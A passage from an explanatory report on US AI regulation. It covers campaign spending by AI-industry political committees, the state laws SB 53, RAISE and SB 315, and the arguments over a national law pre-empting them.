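| Leading the Future | Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | $125 million in 2025, by its own count | One light national rule in place of state laws |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safeguards |
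| Several committees for state elections | Meta | $65 million planned, as The New York Times reported in February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. The money was their own, not OpenAI's, but Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and has an obvious stake in the rules the company must follow. The couple also gave $25 million to a committee that supports President Trump.

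Leading the Future's $125 million is 125 times the maximum fine under SB 53, so its donors are unlikely to be worried about the fines in current state laws. They have more to fear from laws that states might pass later, such as ones that create broad liability for harm or a power to block releases.

The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, co-founded Palantir. The advertisements' focus suggests that the committee did not expect voters to dislike the law.

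Results in the March 2026 primaries were mixed. In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won renomination. Many things decide a primary, so these results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Political spending can also influence legislation without changing an election result, because legislators who see a colleague targeted may decide to avoid AI bills.

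Anthropic has commercial interests here too. Its caution would be less of a competitive disadvantage if rules bound every lab, and it already does much of what SB 53 requires. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulations that suit it. The $500 million threshold weakens this accusation, since it means the state laws barely affect small competitors. The laws would still be more of a burden to a large rival that had done less safety work.

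### Should one national rule replace the state laws?

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the main dispute is still over whether Congress will pass a federal law that overrides (pre-empts) them.

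A single national rule has advantages. A lab trains one model for the whole country, and reporting the same incident to three states under different definitions and deadlines adds no safety. Some dangers also need federal expertise. OpenAI notes in both of its frameworks that nobody can fully study the risk of AI helping to build nuclear weapons without classified information, and Illinois doesn't have that information. California's rules also affect the AI models people use in other states, where voters have no say over California's legislature.

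The burden of complying with several laws is easy to exaggerate, however. The three acts are similar, apply only to companies with very large revenues, and require little beyond what a careful lab would already do. A lab that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour limit will usually meet California's 15-day limit too. The burden would be much heavier if 50 states passed conflicting rules.

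OpenAI supports a national law that builds on the state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, explains that this "reverse federalism" would write the requirements of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into federal law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. At about the same time, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, circulated a draft federal bill.

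This plan could improve on the state laws if it kept their strongest parts, including Illinois's audits, and added larger penalties. A ban on state laws with no federal replacement would remove the few enforceable duties labs now have. Much also depends on whether states could still set stricter rules than the national one. If they couldn't, a company would need to persuade only federal policymakers to keep the requirements weak everywhere.
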